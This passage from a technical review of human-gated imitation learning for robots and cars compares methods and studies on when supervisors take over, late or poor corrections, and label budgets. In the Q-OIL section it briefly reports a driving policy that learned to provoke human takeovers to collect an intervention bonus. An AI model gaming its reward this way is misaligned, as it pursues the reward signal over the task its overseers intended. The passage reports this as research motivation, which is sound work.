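Other studies give the progress account mixed support. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who watched a real robot arm put blocks into holes. Its model predicted the timing of corrections better from seven features of the motion than from path efficiency alone. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions, except when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the path. This fits poorly with the idea that people track progress. However, leaving out whether the arm was heading straight for the goal made some predictions worse, and heading is closer to a rate of progress than distance is.

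The comparison can't establish the researchers' conclusion that people respond to the history of the motion and not just to the current state, because the simpler model also received its one feature for the whole path. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections to learn value functions, assuming that value falls before a correction, either steadily or after a peak. These functions forecast corrections well, which is consistent with people reacting to a decline in value.

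The current state partly predicts when a person will take over. In a test with ten people, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, which uses the current state, predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers. They acknowledge that it does not account for people who wait to see whether the robot will fail in a recoverable way.

A gate that depends on the run's history violates the assumption that g depends only on the current state, but the performance bound for shared control still holds. That bound sums the losses from the learner's actions along a supervised run, and the sum is valid whatever the human's reason for intervening or not. However, the gate's definition no longer determines the size of the gate tolerance, because a gate based on progress can open only after the loss has occurred.

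RLIF is more vulnerable when takeovers depend on how the robot reached a state, because its penalties then depend on that too, and a learner that sees only the current state can't tell the cases apart. With the fitted window of nine steps, the learner would need to see the last ten states. The human's memory may help HG-DAgger a little. A state that the human ignores in a smooth run can receive a label in a run that has gone backwards, so fewer states have no chance of being labeled.

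### Poor corrections and conflicting ones

The corrections in *Q-OIL* were often poor when measured against the reference policy. On average, a corrective action left the robot with 3.16 times as many steps to go as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from success. The human's action was better than the learner's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant or task.

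These figures rely on a learned value function, which may undervalue a sound strategy that the reference policy never tried. Takeovers also tend to start in awkward positions.

Poor corrections violate the assumption that labels are correct, but they don't invalidate the proof. DAgger's bound guarantees only that the learner will come close to the expert who labels the data, so a worse expert lowers the standard. Gated training may have two standards, because the same person acts worse in takeovers than in demonstrations. A user who takes the bound to mean that the learner will match the person's success rate in demonstrations would expect too much.

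The corrections could also differ from the strategy the learner ended up with. In the states where people had taken over, the final policy's action tended to score at least as high as the human's under the reference value function. The policy and the humans both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so the researchers suspect that the two had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

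This finding casts doubt on the assumption that one policy can fit all the labels. If half the labels in a state are "left" and half are "right", the best-in-hindsight loss ε_N stays above zero, however long training goes on. But the evidence is indirect, because the learner in the study found its own solution through rewards, whereas an HG-DAgger learner has only the human's labels. This problem would arise in HG-DAgger only if the labels conflicted with each other, for instance because two supervisors prefer different grasps.

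The paper's learning method, also called Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints about where to explore. The learner earns the task's reward plus a small bonus for every step the human controls. With a single value estimate, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover, and the learner could end up provoking takeovers, as one of the driving policies trained by Peng and colleagues did. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates. Q_task learns from the task reward alone. Q_opt, which guides the policy, learns to match

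task reward + bonus + γ · Q_task(next state, next action).

Because the last term contains no bonuses, the bonus does not spread beyond the human's own steps. A weak imitation term also pulls the policy towards the corrections, and bonuses become rarer as takeovers do. In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while a version with one estimate got worse as the bonus grew. The method can handle bad and conflicting corrections, but it requires a task reward and has no performance bound.

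### Takeovers that come late

Zhu and colleagues model a human who reacts to accumulated error. The gate opens when

c(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c(s_t, a_t) > α,

where c is the human's private judgement of how bad each step was, w sets the length of the window and α is the threshold. An attentive human has a low α and a distracted one a high α.

Suppose a car drifts towards the verge and each step adds 0.02 to the total. With α = 0.1, the human takes over at step 6, when the total first exceeds 0.1. With α = 0.3, the human takes over at step 16. In both cases HG-DAgger gets no human label for step 1, where the drift began, and the later takeover leaves ten more steps unlabelled. If the window covered only ten steps, the total could never exceed 0.2, and a human with α = 0.3 would let the drift continue indefinitely.

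Lateness also raises the gate tolerance ε, which the shared-control bound multiplies by 1/(1−γ). If the costs are losses in return, a human with α = 0.3 lets a single action lose 0.3 without reacting, up from 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the bound's first term rises from 10 to 30. The action that triggers the takeover can lose even more, because the human reacts only after it has happened. The version of the bound that uses the average loss per step is tighter. If one such drift occurs every 100 steps, the average rises from 0.0012 to 0.0032 and the term from 0.12 to 0.32.

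Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). The human rates each takeover afterwards, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that they could no longer prevent. The rating serves as α. A stretch of driving that led to a takeover at a rating of 3 must have a higher total cost than a stretch that led to none at a threshold of 3 or below. From many such pairs, LfDI learns a cost for every state and action that orders these totals correctly. Unlike EIL, it doesn't have to label particular steps before a takeover as bad. The policy then minimises this cost in all recorded states and imitates the human where the human had control.

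One weakness is that the rating describes how dangerous the situation had become, not how long the human waited, so a quick reaction to a sudden emergency also scores 3.

Human supervisors trained cars in three simulated traffic scenes. The paper doesn't report how many supervisors took part. In the table, a failure means crashing, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failures | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failures | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failures |
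|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

LfDI's lead was large on the highway, where the supervisors had taken over more than 2,200 times, and small at the intersection. Some of the lead came from extra runs without a supervisor, which HG-DAgger cannot use. Without those runs, LfDI's failure rate on the highway was 50%. The rate was 58% when the supervisors' own ratings were replaced with the thresholds they had been aiming for.

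These experiments compare methods and don't isolate the effect of delay. The supervisors were also told to tolerate more as training went on, although some delays arose naturally because the supervisors reacted slowly or waited to see whether the car would recover.

The only experiment that varied the delay used a simulated humanoid and a programmed expert. HG-DAgger was trained on three equally large sets of expert data, with short, average and long delays. As the delay grew, its reward fell from 4,165 to 3,714 to 3,343, and its termination figure, for which the paper gives no unit, rose from 2.14 to 4.33 to 6.69. With long delays, LfDI had a reward of 3,863 and a termination figure of 3.99, recovering about 60% of the performance HG-DAgger lost to the delay. The experiment supports the claim that late takeovers make worse training data, but no person took part in it.

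### Tolerance varies with the robot and the supervisor

Zhu and colleagues assume that people become more tolerant as the policy improves, because they come to trust it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) expected the same in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, but found the opposite. Each of their 60 participants supervised a real robot arm through 64 placements. The arm was set to fail in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. When the arm moved directly to its target, people corrected the better robot earlier, with 14.2% of its path left, compared with 4.6% for the weaker one. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

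If people behave this way as a learner improves, their tolerance would fall from the early rounds to the later ones, which would help the finished policy. However, each participant saw a robot whose ability stayed constant.

The study also shows that people don't always approve of what they leave uncorrected. They failed to correct 11% of the weaker robot's failures and 3% of the better one's. They also needlessly corrected 2% of the weaker robot's successes and 10% of the better one's. With the weaker robot, each person therefore left about 21 trials uncorrected, and about five of those, or 26%, were failures. With the better robot, about 1% of uncorrected trials were failures. The paper reports these shares as 4% and 7%, which don't follow from its other rates. EIL would record most of the steps in the uncorrected failures as good enough.

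Operators' experience affects when they intervene, too. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a robot exploring simulated tunnels and getting into difficulty at points the designers had chosen. They timed each intervention against the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. Novices intervened earliest. More experienced operators gave the robot longer to free itself, and it explored more ground after their help than after a novice's. A late takeover can therefore reflect good judgement, but the learner misses the same labels whatever the reason for the delay.

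### Estimating the tolerance

A user can measure the components of the average tolerance separately. Jiang and colleagues measured the delay by showing supervisors recordings with known failures, and the same method can also measure how many failures supervisors miss. In a simulator, a user can estimate the loss per step with a reference value function.

On a real robot, hindsight ratings give a rough ranking of how late each takeover was. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that needs no ratings. If the expert's first movement reverses the robot's last one, the takeover probably came late. The robot decides when to hand over in their system, but the same check would work when the human decides.

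Suppose the learner makes one serious mistake every 200 steps. The human catches 97% of these mistakes after 16 steps, with a loss of 0.32 each, and misses 3%, with a loss of 50 each. The average loss per step is (0.97 × 0.32 + 0.03 × 50)/200 ≈ 0.009, and with γ = 0.99 the bound's first term is about 0.9. Missed mistakes account for more than four-fifths of that term. If the human missed 11%, as people did with the weaker robot, the term would be 2.9.

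Small studies are least informative about such rare misses. To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor misses fewer than 1% of failures, a user would need about 300 test failures with no misses. Recording 200,000 steps does not make up for having only eight people, since steps from the same person are not independent. If a quarter of all supervisors behaved quite differently from the rest, a study of eight people would have a 10% chance of including none of them, and a study of four would have a 32% chance.

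## Robot and driving experiments: how human-gated training performs

People take over late, miss some failures and sometimes steer the robot further from success. Even so, human-gated training has produced working policies, including the one that drove a real car in the 2018 test by Kelly and colleagues. How much the takeovers helped depends on what the same person could have achieved by giving more demonstrations instead. Few studies meet all three requirements for a fair comparison: giving both methods the same number of labels, testing the finished policies without a supervisor, and testing them in situations they didn't train on.

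### A budget of 2,000 watched steps

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) propose a learner that hands control to the expert when it needs help, so nobody has to watch it all the time. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) trains a network to score how strongly the expert would object to an action. The expert's actions get a target of −1, and learner actions that differ from the expert's by more than a threshold get +1. Another loss term passes high scores back to the steps that led to them. The learner hands over control when the score for its action exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on states it has visited. It takes control back once its action is close to the expert's again.

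The tests used two simulators. In MetaDrive, the learner trained on 50 maps and was tested on 50 others. In MiniGrid, it had to navigate rooms and doors while seeing only the nearest squares. In both, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning took the place of the human.

Every method got at most 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. This limit included every step the expert watched for human-gated methods, but only the steps under the expert's control for AIM and other methods that ask for help. The success rates come from 50 unassisted test runs for each of five training runs. PVP is a human-gated method that also learns to make takeovers rarer, and ThriftyDAgger asks for help in states that look new or risky.

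| Method | Driving: labels | Driving: all steps | Driving: success | Grid: labels | Grid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% | 200 | 20% |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 62% | 200 | 34% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% | 2,000 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% | 400 | 63% |
| The expert itself | – | – | 84% | – | 78% |

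HG-DAgger did nearly twice as well as behavioral cloning on new maps, with less than half the labels. This is good evidence for training with human takeovers, although the figures are for each run's best checkpoint, which probably makes every method look a little better than it is.

AIM's lead over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret. AIM had twice as many labels on the driving task because the 5,800 steps it drove by itself did not count as human attention. A real car would need a safety driver for those steps too, and if they were counted, HG-DAgger could have trained for almost four times as long. Cai and colleagues also trained new policies on only the collected labels, and equal numbers of labels from AIM and PVP gave nearly the same success rate. So AIM's labels weren't clearly better than human-gated ones, but AIM collected more labels per step of human attention.

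The simulated human was also unusually helpful because it took over whenever its own action differed enough from the learner's. The paper states this rule only for the warm-up drives but apparently uses it for the human-gated baselines as well. Under this rule, when the simulated human does not take over, it would have done nearly the same thing as the learner, so the learner has no large unlabelled mistakes. In the two-choice counterexample by Spencer and colleagues, it would take over at s0 and supply the missing label. The 61% is therefore weak evidence about supervisors who react only to what they see happen. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no tests with people.

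### Beginners at the keyboard

*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, used human participants. In its method, AGSA, a separate gating program decides when to hand control to the person. The person drives for a few steps, then reports whether the handover was worthwhile and whether they drove better than last time. As in RLIF, the learner gets a penalty for the step before each handover and doesn't copy the person's driving. A policy that is optimal for these penalties is guaranteed a return at most 4ε_r/(1−γ)² below the human's, where ε_r is the largest error in a reward model fitted to the person's comparisons.

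The participants were students with little or no experience of MetaDrive, and the researchers added random control delays and sped up the simulation to imitate remote operation. After 20,000 steps of training, the AGSA learner completed 40% of its unassisted test drives on new maps, compared with 19% for RLIF and 17% for PVP. AGSA needed the person for 7,900 steps, while RLIF and PVP, the two human-gated methods, needed them for all 20,000. Behaviour cloning, trained on 30,000 steps of human driving, completed 7% of its drives, and one method in which the learner asks for help completed 6%. The remaining three methods, all based on imitation, never completed a drive.

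The test doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because AGSA's participants also gave ratings that the other methods didn't receive. It also didn't include HG-DAgger. Still, PVP reached 62% with a competent program as its expert and 17% with beginners, even though the beginners' version had ten times as many steps. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a gap that large is a reason not to assume that results with simulated experts will hold for people.

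### Equal time on a real robot

*MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison between takeovers and extra demonstrations. A robot arm had to push a cube past a line on a lower or upper shelf without hitting anything, then withdraw. The first policy for each shelf learned from 30 demonstrations. An operator then added about two minutes of control per shelf, either as takeovers or as ordinary demonstrations. At 20 labels per second, each method produced roughly 2,300 labels for the lower shelf and 2,600 for the upper. Each policy then made 50 unassisted attempts per shelf, with the cube in varying positions.

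| Added data | Lower shelf | Upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 48% |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 58% | 46% |
| Takeovers at random moments | 62% | 60% |
| Takeovers when the operator chose | 72% | 68% |

With the two tasks pooled, operator-timed takeovers beat extra demonstrations by 18 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 31. They also beat randomly timed takeovers by 9 points, but that difference could easily be luck. Heo and colleagues note that they collected only one dataset per condition, so a lucky batch of corrections could explain part of the gain. They matched the time the operator spent in control but not the time spent watching. If watching counted toward the effort per label discussed earlier, some of the advantage would disappear.

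Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, found the same ranking in a harder task, where a two-armed robot had to put a shirt on a hanger and hang it up. With the same amount of human data, HG-DAgger did better than full demonstrations in 60 test trials per policy. In a third approach, which beat both, the operator first moved the robot back to a familiar position, then finished the current stage of the task, and the run ended there. Trained on five hours of data in total, this policy succeeded in 78% of trials.

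### Large policies that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. They are large pretrained networks fine-tuned on robot data. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested what human corrections add to one of these models, π0.5. They fine-tuned it on 2,520 demonstrations of simulated household tasks and collected its failures. One operator then took over from points close to where each failure began, producing 2,320 successful recoveries for training. The protocol set those points, so the study doesn't test when humans would choose to intervene.

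On 240 failures that neither policy had trained on, all in familiar tasks, the policy trained on recoveries finished the task 29.4 percentage points more often than a comparison policy trained for the same number of updates on the old demonstrations. This rules out extra training as the explanation, but the comparison policy received no new labels. Also training on the failed runs, with a value-based method, gave no clear further gain.

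From ordinary starting positions, however, the success rate of the policy trained on recoveries was 30.0 percentage points lower than the original model's. A test that started only from failures would not have shown this drop.

*TimelyDAgger* did give every method the same number of expert actions. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three vision-language-action models in simulation after changing an object's position, orientation or type. A program acted as the expert, and in the stand-in for human gating it took over when a preset rule detected failure. Cloning from full demonstrations beat this gate in 12 of 15 combinations of model and task. The average scores were close, at 49% for cloning and 47% for the gate, mainly because cloning scored 0% in one task where the gate scored 63%. The policies ran without expert help during testing, but under the same kinds of changes that the expert had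 already demonstrated.

The result was probably weak because the gate opened too late. In a separate test on a drawer task, the researchers fixed the moment of takeover in advance. With the same number of expert actions, taking over at once, which amounts to a full demonstration, led to 42% success, and taking over at step 80 led to 78%. A full demonstration uses many of its labels on things the model can already do, while a very late takeover misses the action that needs correcting. So neither takeovers nor demonstrations are better in general, even for a fixed number of labels.

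Human-gated training outperformed training on full demonstrations when a real robot had to plug in a cable. But the paper reports these results from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials, so they deserve less weight than the simulation results.

The best-known results with large policies don't help settle the matter. *π\*0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) more than doubled the rate at which a robot completed some of its hardest tasks, but it combined human corrections with reinforcement learning on the robot's own runs, so the gain can't be attributed to the corrections alone. In *SimPT* (2026), HG-DAgger reached 82% on seven simulated tasks, compared with 76% for the same reinforcement-learning method and 67% for the policy before correction. That is encouraging for plain imitation, but the 67% baseline doesn't show how well the policy would have done if trained on an equal amount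 of new demonstrations instead.

### Why it can work without a proof

One explanation is that the initial demonstrations already cover most of the states the human leaves unlabelled. *FailPoint-X* partly supports this. When Li and colleagues mixed demonstrations back in with the recoveries, the loss from ordinary starts shrank from 30.0 to 16.5 points. Under a stricter time limit it shrank only from 33.2 to 30.9 points, so most of the improvement came from runs that finished after that limit. Adding the demonstrations also made the policy worse at recovering from failures. Missing labels aren't the only possible cause of the damage, since fine-tuning a network on any narrow set of data can make it worse at what it learned before.

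If demonstrations covered the approved states completely, training on the learner's own steps there would add nothing. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pixel-UMI* with a mobile robot that folded boxes and hung up jackets. They trained on the same 120 corrected runs per task, with and without the stretches the learner had controlled. Average task progress was 7% before any corrections, 70% with the human's segments alone, and 80% with the complete runs. This fits Spencer and colleagues' argument that it is informative when the human doesn't intervene. But each policy had only 20 trials per task, and the complete runs also contained more data. The original demonstrations came from people wearing sensors, not from the robot, so they probably covered the robot's states less well than usual.

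Hu and colleagues also add data recorded while the learner is in control, but only from runs that succeed without any takeover. They describe this as consistent with HG-DAgger, although the 2018 algorithm adds no such runs. Some of the success credited to "HG-DAgger" may therefore come from versions that partly fix its rule for choosing training data.

Another explanation is that neural networks generalise from the corrections to states nobody labelled. In *FailPoint-X*, the recoveries transferred to new failures but not to ordinary progress through the task, where the missing labels matter most.

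Experiments with full labelling show how much it helps to label the learner's own states. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares two policies, each trained on 26,373 labels from a teacher. The policy trained on the teacher's states succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes, and the policy trained on the learner's states succeeded in 87.8%. The benefit can vary greatly between tasks. In *DreamVLA* (2026), three rounds of DAgger gave a 54% success rate on one simulated task, compared with 0% for training on an equal number of expert runs, but on another task the rates were 60% and 54%. Human-gated labels presumably capture part of this benefit, since takeovers start in states the learner reached. None of these newer studies compares a human-gated learner with a fully labelled one, so it is unknown how much of the benefit they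 capture.

The tasks may also be forgiving. A robot that misses a shirt collar can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time and a miss changes nothing, three attempts succeed 78% of the time. Because the learner can recover from its own mistakes, u_π is small and the earlier bounds don't grow with the square of the horizon. Hu and colleagues found that policies from later rounds made more recoveries in their successful runs and also succeeded more often. Later policies also had more training data, so the correlation doesn't prove that retrying caused the improvement. Retrying also wouldn't help a car that gets one chance to brake.

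In one of their simulated tests, ending each run after the takeover gave better policies than letting the learner continue from where the human had left it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the learner would seldom reach the later states by itself, which is the mismatch between π_b and π that the shared-control bounds measure. Stopping early also shifted the label budget towards the first stages of the task, where a failure ruins everything after it. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed to the improvement.

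### Fewer takeovers, same learner

A falling takeover rate is weak evidence that human-gated training is working, though reports often present it as a sign of progress. The rate can also fall because the supervisor becomes more tolerant. Suppose a car drifts off centre ten times an hour, by anything up to a metre, with all distances equally likely. A supervisor who steps in at 40 centimetres takes over six times an hour. If they get used to the car and wait until 80 centimetres, the rate falls by two-thirds, to two an hour, even though the car drives exactly as before.

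Even with a programmed expert, which doesn't get tired or more trusting, the share of steps the expert controls can be a misleading measure of how good the policy is. In the driving experiment by Cai and colleagues, the expert controlled 45% of steps when training HG-DAgger and 19% when training PVP, yet the finished policies succeeded equally often.
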